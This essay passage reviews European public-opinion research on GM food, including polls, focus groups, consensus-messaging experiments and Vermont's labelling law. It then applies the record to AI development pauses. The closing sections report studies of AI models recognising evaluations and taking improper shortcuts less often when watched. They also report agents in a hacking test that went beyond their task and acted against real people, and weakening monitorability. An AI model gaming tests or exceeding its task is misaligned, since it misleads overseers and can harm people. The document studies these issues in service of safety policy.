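The researchers used barcodes from household purchases to identify 500 people who had bought at least one GM-labelled product in 2007 and 500 who had not. Most GM-labelled products on sale were cooking oils made from soya or maize, or foods containing them, such as margarine and crisps. The researchers then asked both groups about their shopping. According to the European Commission's 2010 research review, 48% of the buyers thought they did not buy GM-labelled food, while almost 23% of the non-buyers thought they did. The two groups' attitudes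 did not differ significantly.

The project also questioned Polish and British people living in the United States, where GM food needed no label. More than half knew that shops sold it unlabelled, but 73% of those questioned made no effort to identify and avoid it.

The researchers concluded that most people do not actively avoid GM food and are not greatly concerned about it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain, because someone who buys GM oil without noticing the label has not decided to accept it. About 60% said they did not know how to tell a GM product from an ordinary one, even after the EU had rewritten its labelling law to let them choose between the two. Most also said they would not buy GM food even if it were cheaper, healthier or better for the environment.

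The study also cannot show how many Europeans bought GM food, because the two groups were equal in size by design. Even the count of products is doubtful. The project's account says researchers found no GM-labelled food in Germany, Sweden or Slovenia, but its table lists 29 products in Germany, 22 in Sweden and 13 in Slovenia.

CONSUMERCHOICE is still a useful correction to the opinion polls. Dislike of GM food was widespread, but for most people it was not strong enough to make them check labels. Ministers and supermarkets heard mainly from the people who did care, so they could easily have overestimated how strong it was.

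### Why later surveys do not continue the series

The Commission and EFSA have kept asking about GM food, usually as one item among many in surveys on food safety. Their results can't be added to the table of support above, because they asked whether people worried about GM food, not whether they thought it should be encouraged. The European Commission's *Special Eurobarometer 354*, a 2010 survey on food risks, warns that a survey "frames issues in a particular way" and that people can choose only from the answers offered.

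The 2010 and 2019 food-safety surveys cannot be compared directly because they asked different questions. In 2010, interviewers read out a list of possible risks and asked how worried people were about each one. About two thirds were worried about GM ingredients. In 2019, people chose up to five topics that concerned them most, and only about a quarter chose GM ingredients. Someone who worried about GM food, but worried more about pesticides, antibiotics, additives, bacteria and pollution, would count as worried in the first survey but not in the second. Concern may have fallen over those nine years, but these two figures cannot show whether it did.

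Campaigners have made the same kind of mistake in the other direction. GMWatch's *Eurobarometer* (2010) reposts a November 2010 statement in which Greenpeace announced that opposition to GM food was growing and compared the new result with the 58% opposed in a 2007 survey about the environment. Greenpeace should have used the biotechnology surveys, in which opposition rose from 57% in 2005 to 61% in 2010, so it was probably still right about the trend.

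### Did the research make any difference?

Only one of the five surveys came soon after a research review. Interviewers conducted it in September and October 2002, a year after the first review's reassuring findings came out. Support rose slightly that year, and the review could have had a small effect, but support fell in Germany and Italy, where people could have heard the same news. The second review came out after the last survey, so the surveys can't show whether it affected opinion.

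The trend also can't show what effect the research had, because support might have fallen even faster without it. The research may have reassured some people while the halt or the new labels worried others, and the total would hide both effects. Interviewers in 2010 didn't ask people whether they had heard of any safety research. If hardly anyone had, the surveys would mostly be evidence of how little the research was publicized.

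British support for GM food fell by 11 points between 2002 and 2005, close to the average fall of 10 points across the fifteen countries, despite the bad headlines about Britain's farm-scale trials in October 2003. If the trials moved British opinion, the effect was too small for these surveys to detect. To find out whether safety findings change people's minds, researchers have to show the findings to some people and not to others.

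## Do safety findings change minds? Focus groups and experiments

When researchers tell people that scientists consider GM food safe, people's own beliefs move a little in that direction, at least briefly. But Europeans in focus groups on GM crops also asked many questions that no safety finding could answer.

### What people asked about

During the halt, the Commission paid for PABE, a study of public attitudes. The call for proposals said the research should help "improve rationality and balance in the ongoing public dialogue". The researchers came to think that this view of the public was part of the problem.

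Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001), in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, describe 55 discussion groups with 432 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, held from September 1998 until late 1999. There were groups of churchgoers, parents, unemployed people and people with scientific training, but as far as possible nobody who worked in farming or biotechnology. The moderator asked about food and farming in general for the first half hour, then introduced GMOs with a short definition and examples such as Bt maize. The researchers gave little information so they could see what knowledge people would use by themselves.

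Groups in all five countries raised much the same questions. They asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and who would be held responsible if something went wrong. They also asked whether anyone had studied the long-term effects. A feeding trial or field experiment can help answer only the last of these questions.

Participants readily admitted that they knew little about genetic engineering, and they relied more on what they had seen institutions do. They often brought up BSE, and thought it was typical of officials to call a product safe, admit no uncertainty, and act only when a scandal forced them to. Participants did not demand zero risk. They accepted that science could not predict everything, but distrusted officials who would not say so.

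Some of their questions were close to those biologists were studying, such as whether Bt maize would kill useful insects and how soon pests would become resistant. They wondered about these things even in countries where the press had not yet covered either issue.

Officials and companies often blamed opposition to GM crops on ignorance. Their favourite evidence was a Eurobarometer survey question in which people judged whether it was true or false that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. Marris and colleagues often heard that 70% of Europeans believed this. In the 1999 survey, 35% believed it, 35% knew it was false, and 30% said they did not know.

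PABE cannot show how many Europeans shared the groups' views. All the Spanish groups were in Catalonia and all the German ones in Baden-Württemberg. The researchers also started with a list of likely themes from earlier work, including past experience of untrustworthy institutions, so they were partly looking for the themes they found. However, the groups differed much less than they had expected. The main limitation is that the researchers showed nobody any safety findings, so PABE cannot show whether a good study would have changed people's minds.

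### Britain's GM Nation? debate

In the summer of 2003 the British government paid for a six-week public debate called GM Nation?, before it decided on the crops in the farm-scale trials. The debate's official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, report in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005) that about 20,000 people went to more than 600 meetings and that the organisers received 36,553 feedback forms, on paper or through the website. According to Dawn's *Anti-GM lobby gains ground in Europe*, people said on 54% of the forms that GM crops should never be grown in Britain.

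The participants had chosen to take part, and collecting more forms does not correct for that. If they had been a random sample, the 54% would have been accurate to within about half a percentage point. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared the forms with a survey of 1,363 people selected to represent the British public. They concluded that the forms were not fully representative, and that many people had mixed feelings about GM crops.

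The polling company MORI carried out that survey, and Ipsos' *GM Food* gives the results alongside those of two earlier MORI polls that asked the same question:

| Opinion of GM food | February 2003 | June 2003 | July–September 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| Neither | 25% | 33% | 39% |
| Oppose | 56% | 46% | 36% |
| Don't know or no answer | 5% | 7% | 11% |

Opposition fell by 20 points in about six months, but support did not rise, so no opponents seem to have become supporters. The debate may have made some people less certain. The order of the questions could also explain part of the change, since people in the last survey answered several questions about GM food before this one.

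The organisers had expected the self-selection problem, so they also recruited 77 ordinary people into ten closed groups. Each group met twice, and the organisers asked members to read about GM crops in the two weeks between meetings. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that these people became more convinced of the medical benefits but also more worried about the risks. They wanted GM crops delayed rather than abandoned.

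Times Higher Education's headline *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) then turned this into a general rule. That is too strong, because the 77 people chose much of their own reading and were not compared with a similar group that read nothing. A House of Commons committee also complained, in TSO's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), that the government's science review and the farm-scale results came out too late to inform the debate. GM Nation? was therefore a poor test of whether safety findings persuade people. According to Rowe and colleagues, it also had little influence on ministers.

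### Telling people that scientists agree

In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random which participants see the evidence. Some might read that about nine in ten scientists consider GM food safe, while the others read something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. With enough people, the two groups should be alike in everything except what they read, so a difference in their answers most likely comes from the message.

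The 2022 meta-analysis *Scientific consensus communication about contested science* combines 43 experiments on communicating the scientific consensus about GM food, climate change and vaccination. A single message raised people's estimate of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the scientific finding by only 0.12. The effects were very similar for GM food and climate change.

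People mostly accepted that scientists agreed but changed their own views much less. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the message would be more convinced of the finding than 55% of those who had not read it, and more convinced that scientists agreed than 71% of them.

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small but could still matter. If 28% of people support GM food, as in the older EU countries in 2010, and a message raises everyone's support by that amount, the share of supporters would rise to about 32%. This estimate is generous, because someone can come to believe that GM food is safe without wanting more of it, and because the effect might fade.

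A small experiment can easily miss an effect of this size. By the same arithmetic as in the rat trials, researchers would need about 1,090 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12. With 200 in each group, they could reliably detect only effects of 0.28 or more.

During the halt, Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer gave consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain different kinds of information about GM foods. They reported in *The biotechnology communication paradox* (2003) that none of it improved consumers' attitudes, and all of it made them less likely to choose the GM product. Scholderer and Frewer thought the information had mainly reminded people of what they already felt. They did not test a simple statement that scientists agree, so their result does not contradict the meta-analysis, but it suggests that not every reassuring leaflet will help.

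A longer explanation may work better. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding ‘Scientific Consensus’ May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs, but Not Climate Change* describes experiments in which Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues taught people with mistaken beliefs what a scientific consensus is, then told them what most scientists thought about the topic. For GM food, this corrected more beliefs than only telling them what most scientists thought. It was less effective for climate change.

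### Prior beliefs and confident opponents

For *Cognitive biases in the assimilation of scientific information* (2015), Brandon McFadden and Jayson Lusk asked Americans what they believed about GM food and global warming, gave them statements from scientific bodies, and asked again. People's earlier beliefs strongly affected how they interpreted the statements. After reading that GM food was safe, about 12% thought it was less safe than they had before. Some of them may have misread the text or answered a little differently the second time.

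McFadden and Lusk point to several biases, such as scrutinising unwelcome evidence more closely. But two people can also draw different conclusions from the same statement without either of them making a mistake. Suppose a regulator always calls a safe food safe, but would also call an unsafe one safe with probability *f*. Someone who starts out thinking that the food is safe with probability *p* should, after hearing the regulator call it safe, believe this with probability:

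*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

| Chance that the regulator would call an unsafe food safe | Belief in safety, starting from 50% | Belief in safety, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 71% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 80% | 56% | 24% |

People who trust the regulator learn a lot from the announcement, but those who think officials would say the same thing whatever the truth can reasonably learn almost nothing from it. Many people in the PABE groups seem to have seen officials roughly this way after BSE.

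The most extreme opponents may also be harder to reach because they think they understand GM food better than they do. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, tested Americans' knowledge of science and genetics and asked how well they thought they understood GM food. People with more extreme opposition scored lower on the test but rated their understanding higher. Samples from France and Germany gave similar results.

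The finding by Fernbach and colleagues does not show that ignorance causes opposition. People who already dislike GM food may avoid learning about it, and the researchers did not teach anyone genetics to see whether opinions changed. The finding is also weak evidence about ordinary doubters. The PABE participants were modest about what they knew, and in the 2003 MORI survey only 19% of people considered themselves well informed about GM food. Information is more likely to sway people like these than the small group who are sure they are already well informed.

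### Labels in Vermont

Vermont was the only American state to put a compulsory labelling law for GM food into effect, in July 2016. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, estimated that opposition to GM food in Vermont fell by 19% after the law took effect. Opponents of labels had argued that shoppers would instead take them as a warning.

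This is a natural experiment. Researchers did not decide who would see labels, and neither did individual shoppers, because a state law imposed them on everyone in Vermont and on nobody elsewhere. The legislature had also passed the law without a ballot measure, as Fortune (2018) notes, so Vermonters had not been through a referendum campaign that might have changed their opinions by itself. Kolodinsky and Lusk could therefore use the rest of the country to estimate what would have happened without labels:

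effect = (Vermont after − Vermont before) − (United States after − United States before)

Alliance for Science's *Labeling decreases opposition toward GMOs, study finds* (2018) describes a study that collected answers from more than 7,800 people between 2014 and 2017. In that study, opposition to GMOs fell in Vermont while it continued to rise nationally.

The calculation works only if Vermont would otherwise have followed the national trend, and there are reasons to doubt that. Vermonters were asked how strongly they opposed GM food, while the national sample was asked how concerned they were about it, according to Purdue University's *Ag economists*, so equal changes in the two measures may not mean the same thing. Because the comparison relies on one state, some other local event could also have caused the change. Vermont's law had been in effect for only about four weeks when a federal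 law overrode it at the end of July 2016, although many companies kept their labels.

Still, it is fairly good evidence that labels did not frighten people. The labels may even have reassured them. Some PABE participants had wanted labels partly to show that companies "have nothing to hide", and a label also lets a worried shopper avoid the product. Unlike most European shoppers, people in Vermont could find the labels on ordinary groceries and see their neighbours buying those products.

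### Ignorance, distrust or no benefit?

The case for informing people is stronger than its critics acknowledge. Lack of information is the only explanation of opposition that researchers have tested in many randomised experiments, and informing people moves opinion in the expected direction. Most people have probably never heard of the Commission's reviews, and one short message is very little exposure compared with years of frightening headlines. If a single message has a small effect, repeated messages from many sources might have a larger one.

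But most people in these experiments came to accept that scientists agreed, while their own beliefs changed much less. Distrust can help explain why. Hardly anyone can check a rat study, so believing it means relying on the people who ran it, paid for it and approved it. In the MORI survey, only 19% were confident that the British government regulated GM food adequately, and 55% were not. Marris and colleagues argue that institutions could regain trust only through years of better conduct, such as admitting past errors and punishing fraud. That is plausible, but it is much harder to test than the effect of a message, and no experiment has yet shown that it would work.

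Others blame the lack of benefit. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which analysed the 1999 Eurobarometer, concluded that people would not accept the perceived risks of a new biotechnology if they saw no real benefits. In the MORI survey, 34% said GM food had no benefits at all for them. People in the PABE groups also asked whether it would benefit others, such as patients, farmers or poor countries. One participant said that if tomatoes were threatened with extinction, people would agree to try modifying them. Proof that a product is harmless would not give people who think this way a reason to buy it if they saw no need for it.

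These explanations are compatible, and distrust may well be the most important. People in the PABE groups liked the idea of using less pesticide but doubted that it would happen, so companies that promised benefits met the same disbelief as officials who promised safety. If distrust did matter most, more safety research would have helped mainly with people who already trusted those publishing it.

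The experiments are better evidence about individual beliefs than about politics. Most used American participants, who live in a country where GM food has been on sale since the 1990s. Researchers usually asked for opinions soon after participants had read the message, and did not measure whether anyone voted differently or wrote to a minister.

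## What the case implies for safety evidence produced during an AI pause

The experiments on GM food measured what people believed. The European halt is also evidence of what governments do with reassuring research. The same question applies to AI, since some scientists and campaigners want companies to stop developing more capable systems until researchers know how to make them safe. If research during such a pause went well, would the people in charge end the pause because of the findings?

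The halt can inform an AI pause only by analogy. It is one case, about a different technology, so it can show what is possible but not how likely it is. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes independently of it, distinguishes between progress in making AI safe, the ability to measure its risks, and the ability to hold development back. In Europe, scientists became much better at measuring the risks of GM crops, while governments' restraint on planting them hardly changed.

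### A model, a warning or a badly written condition

Supporters of an AI pause can treat the halt as a model. European campaigners had no GM disaster to point to, their protests were often small, and the companies they opposed were rich. They still won, with the help of Green ministers, an uneasy public and voting rules that let a minority of governments block approvals. On this reading, a pause can begin without proof of danger. Scientists can study the risks while it lasts, as they did in Britain's farm-scale trials, and lawmakers can use the time to write better rules. Campaigners might also decide to talk about injustice more than probabilities, since risk estimates draw few people to protests.

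That advice could make a pause easier to win but harder to end with safety evidence. A rat study could reassure only the people who opposed GM crops for health reasons. An AI campaign might similarly bring together people who fear extinction, workers who fear for their jobs and artists who object to how companies use their work. If researchers then learned to control advanced AI, the workers and artists would still object, and would be entitled to, because that research wouldn't address their concerns.

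Opponents of a long pause can read the same history as a warning. Nobody can prove that a complicated AI system is safe, especially if it might hide its aims, so a pause that requires proof may never end. Governments can also extend a pause meant to be short. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month suspension of its plan to keep old reactors running longer, then decided to close all its reactors. Swiss voters banned the growing of GM crops for five years, and parliament has since extended the ban to twenty-five.

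Ending an AI pause might also look more dangerous the longer it lasted. Chips and methods would keep improving, so companies could train a much more capable model as soon as the pause ended. Meanwhile, people would go without whatever medical and economic benefits AI would have brought. Governments might need very intrusive surveillance to enforce a worldwide pause for decades, because training a powerful model would keep getting cheaper.

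The GM record supports part of this warning. Since the halt began, the EU has approved hardly any GM crops for planting but dozens for import, so a pause can end for one use of a technology and continue for another. Other pauses have ended quickly. In 1974, biologists agreed to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed the work the next year after a conference agreed on precautions.

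A long pause is also not a failure if the danger lasts as long. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk from AI very small. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants a pause as soon as possible.

A third reading is that evidence affects a pause only when the condition for ending the pause specifies that evidence. The five governments behind the European halt had asked for new laws, so safety findings could not meet their condition, and the Commission approved a crop once those laws were in force. In Britain, the government and industry had agreed to wait for research on farmland wildlife, and ministers largely followed the results. Swiss researchers found no special risk in GM plants, but parliament, which had never promised to act on such a finding,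 extended the ban.

This reading fits the record best, though naming the evidence was not always enough. Only one of the five governments voted for the sweet corn after getting the laws it had asked for. The EU named the research to be considered in reviewing the compulsory rat trials, but the Commission still missed its deadline for the review. The halt ended in 2004 because the law let the Commission decide when ministers could not. A useful exit condition must therefore also specify which result would count, who judges it, and what happens if they do nothing.

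Clear conditions may also be less effective than the British case suggests, because a government that agrees to a precise test may already be more willing than others to accept the result.

### Scientific consensus and public consent

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It defines this as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that they want the ban to stay until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

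In the GM case, official reviews provided something like the scientific consensus, but the public support was missing. The Commission's second book and the US National Academies both found no special danger in the technique. In 2010, though, only 28% of people with an opinion in the older EU countries wanted GM food encouraged. If Europe had banned GM food on the statement's terms, the ban would have continued.

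Critics also disputed that there was a consensus on GM crops. The statement on superintelligence sets no threshold for either of its conditions and does not specify who would judge whether they are met. Its scientific condition is also harder to meet than one about existing products, because scientists would have to agree about a system that nobody has built yet.

Meeting the scientific condition might do little to bring public support, since telling people that scientists agreed about GM food changed their own beliefs only slightly. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, however, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Taken literally, this answer suggests that many of them would have no objection once scientists agreed. But some may have been expressing general caution, and the institute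 was campaigning for the position that the poll supported.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The closest figure Hardin reports is that 5% supported the current unregulated development. The rest could include people who want modest rules, a complete ban or something else, and people with no opinion. As with the European surveys on GM food, the size of the opposition depends on how the pollster counts people who are neither clearly for nor clearly against.

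Asking openly for public consent is still more honest than disguising every objection as a safety concern, as European governments often did before 2015. People might not want superintelligence even if scientists could control it, and a democracy can act on that. Researchers would also know from the start that their work could meet only one of the statement's two conditions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which describes the scientific condition well but leaves out public support.

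### Six weeks, fourteen days and three repairs

Newer pauses and proposals have more definite endings. The most prominent comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In November 2026 it announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model until January. Its chief executive wants the industry to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first (Amodei, 2026).

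Governments could be involved in some of these endings, while others depend on one organisation:

| Pause or proposal | What would end it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | At least six weeks, and enough progress on security and alignment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's experimental wait before using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days | Anthropic, by a fixed rule |
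| The legal waiting period that Amodei suggests | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | The law, though an agency could extend it |
| The pause that Lifland wants | High confidence in how to build dangerous AI safely, or the failure of talks with China | Governments |
| A British institute's pause in its riskiest hacking tests | Three changes to how it ran them | The institute |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts the paragraph of Amodei's essay that announces the delay. In it, Amodei says Anthropic delayed training mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (getting it to behave as people intend). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress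 by January.

Both reasons concern safety, so good research could help to end this delay. But the paragraph announcing it does not specify how much better the security or alignment has to be. Many European governments had little to lose by waiting during the GM crop halt, whereas Anthropic loses some of its lead every week, so it is more likely to resume too early than to wait forever.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could know the delay was real, since the company might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader thought somebody would expose such a pretence. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, and they may be a better safeguard if they can check the delay and publish what they find.

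The delay may not slow AI down much. Lifland reports a model in which it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research continues, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait might matter more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explains that this wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", before the company uses it in research to make later models more capable. In Lifland's model, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later if the wait applied throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, so the difference between days and weeks is more informative than the exact numbers.

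A fixed wait cannot drag on as the halt did, but its length does not depend on the evidence. Testers could find nothing wrong on the first day or a serious fault on the thirteenth, and the wait would still end on the fourteenth, after which the company would need some other reason to hold the model back. Findings could have more effect under Amodei's suggested law, because an agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a model that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

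Lifland supports giving the government that power but expects arguments over how to use it, because the science of assessing AI risks is still weak. This is a strong objection, because European ministers often received a favourable scientific opinion on a crop and still did not approve it. It is one reason to prefer limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which Lifland also recommends, since an inspector can measure computing power without first deciding how dangerous a model is.

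The pause Lifland proposes would have the problem too, since somebody would have to judge when confidence was high enough. It could also end without any safety finding. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

The clearest example of a condition that worked comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone far beyond their task and acted against real people. Its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised to tighten limits on the agents' internet access, monitor tests as they ran, and reconsider how it designed them. By 1 October, it had made these changes and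 could resume most of its testing.

The institute wanted to resume and could meet these conditions by its own efforts. Like the EU's labelling laws, they required action, so nobody had to agree that AI was safe. Conditions of this kind are easier to meet than a demand for scientific consensus. They protect people only if the promised changes address the danger, and someone still has to judge whether they do.

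### Where AI differs from GM crops

Scientists could study GM crops during the halt because the crops already existed and farmers elsewhere were growing them. The data on monarch butterflies came from American fields, and researchers could test the grain on rats. AI researchers can also learn much from existing models, but some questions are about abilities that only more capable models will have. If a worldwide pause prevented companies from training such models, scientists couldn't test them. Applications for European field trials fell sharply during the halt even though trials stayed legal, so an AI pause could also reduce research that it formally allowed.

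This makes findings less likely to end an AI pause, unless the rules let researchers train some new models under strict supervision. A pause in only one country would leave researchers more to study, as the European halt did, because companies abroad would keep building models, but it would also do less to prevent the danger.

AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A plant can grow differently in a greenhouse than in a field, but not because it knows it is being studied. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety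 tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level in a few months.

Awareness of being tested need not change a model's behaviour, but it seems to have done so in one small experiment. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of another new Claude model on a task designed to tempt it into an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when its instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version of the model, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

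Even so, a test could mislead. If a model cheats in 34% of independent runs, the chance that a tester sees no cheating in twenty runs is 0.66²⁰, or about one in 4,000. If it cheats in 7%, the chance is 0.93²⁰, or 23%. More runs would solve the problem at 7%, just as more rats would help in a feeding trial. But if a model never cheated when it recognised a test, running more tests that it could recognise would not expose it.

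Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did better in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and wrong explanations moved the results in opposite directions. peralice's added line mentioned both the test and what it measured, which might explain why it had such a large effect.

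Scientists can also monitor models in use, usually by having another AI review their actions and written reasoning. But this is becoming less reliable too. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

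For these reasons, reassuring results about AI are less convincing than reassuring results about maize, and sceptics have better reason to doubt them than most critics of GM crops had. This strengthens the warning about an indefinite pause. It may also be an argument for some kind of pause, because scientists could study the same models for longer before harder-to-test ones arrived.

AI research may also find danger. The AI Security Institute writes that alignment "is not solved", and its own incident shows that models sometimes do things their operators did not intend. In the GM case, officials seem to have acted more readily on evidence of harm than on reassurance. The British government opposed two crops throughout the EU after finding fewer weeds, while favourable opinions on many other crops won few votes. Findings of danger could therefore influence an AI pause more than reassuring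 findings would, mainly by making it longer.

Findings of danger could make a pause easier to end if they were specific. The butterfly researchers found that one Bt maize had far too much toxin in its pollen, so regulators could treat it differently from the others. The hacking incident gave the British institute a list of things to fix. A vague fear that a model might have hidden aims doesn't identify anything to fix. Companies and governments that want to continue development may also dismiss findings of danger, much as European ministers set aside findings of safety.

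Shoppers saw little benefit in GM food, but more than a billion people already use AI. That should make the public readier to accept good safety findings, and quicker to object if a pause continued without a reason. But in an October 2026 poll reported in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Many people evidently use AI and still want its development to slow down. A pause on training new models would let them keep using existing ones, so they might feel little need to end it. European livestock farmers were in a similar position, since they could import GM soya while governments refused to let anyone plant new GM crops.

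Competition is much stronger in AI than it was in GM crops. Europe could easily afford what the delay to Bt maize cost its growers. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Governments or companies might therefore end a pause before the research was finished if a rival had not stopped.

The research would also have less time. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that work to prevent risks could keep up. Outside evaluators have since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News. The EU's two-year rat study of NK603 maize was still useful when it ended because farmers were still growing the same maize. A two-year study of an AI model would probably end long after the developer had replaced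 the model.
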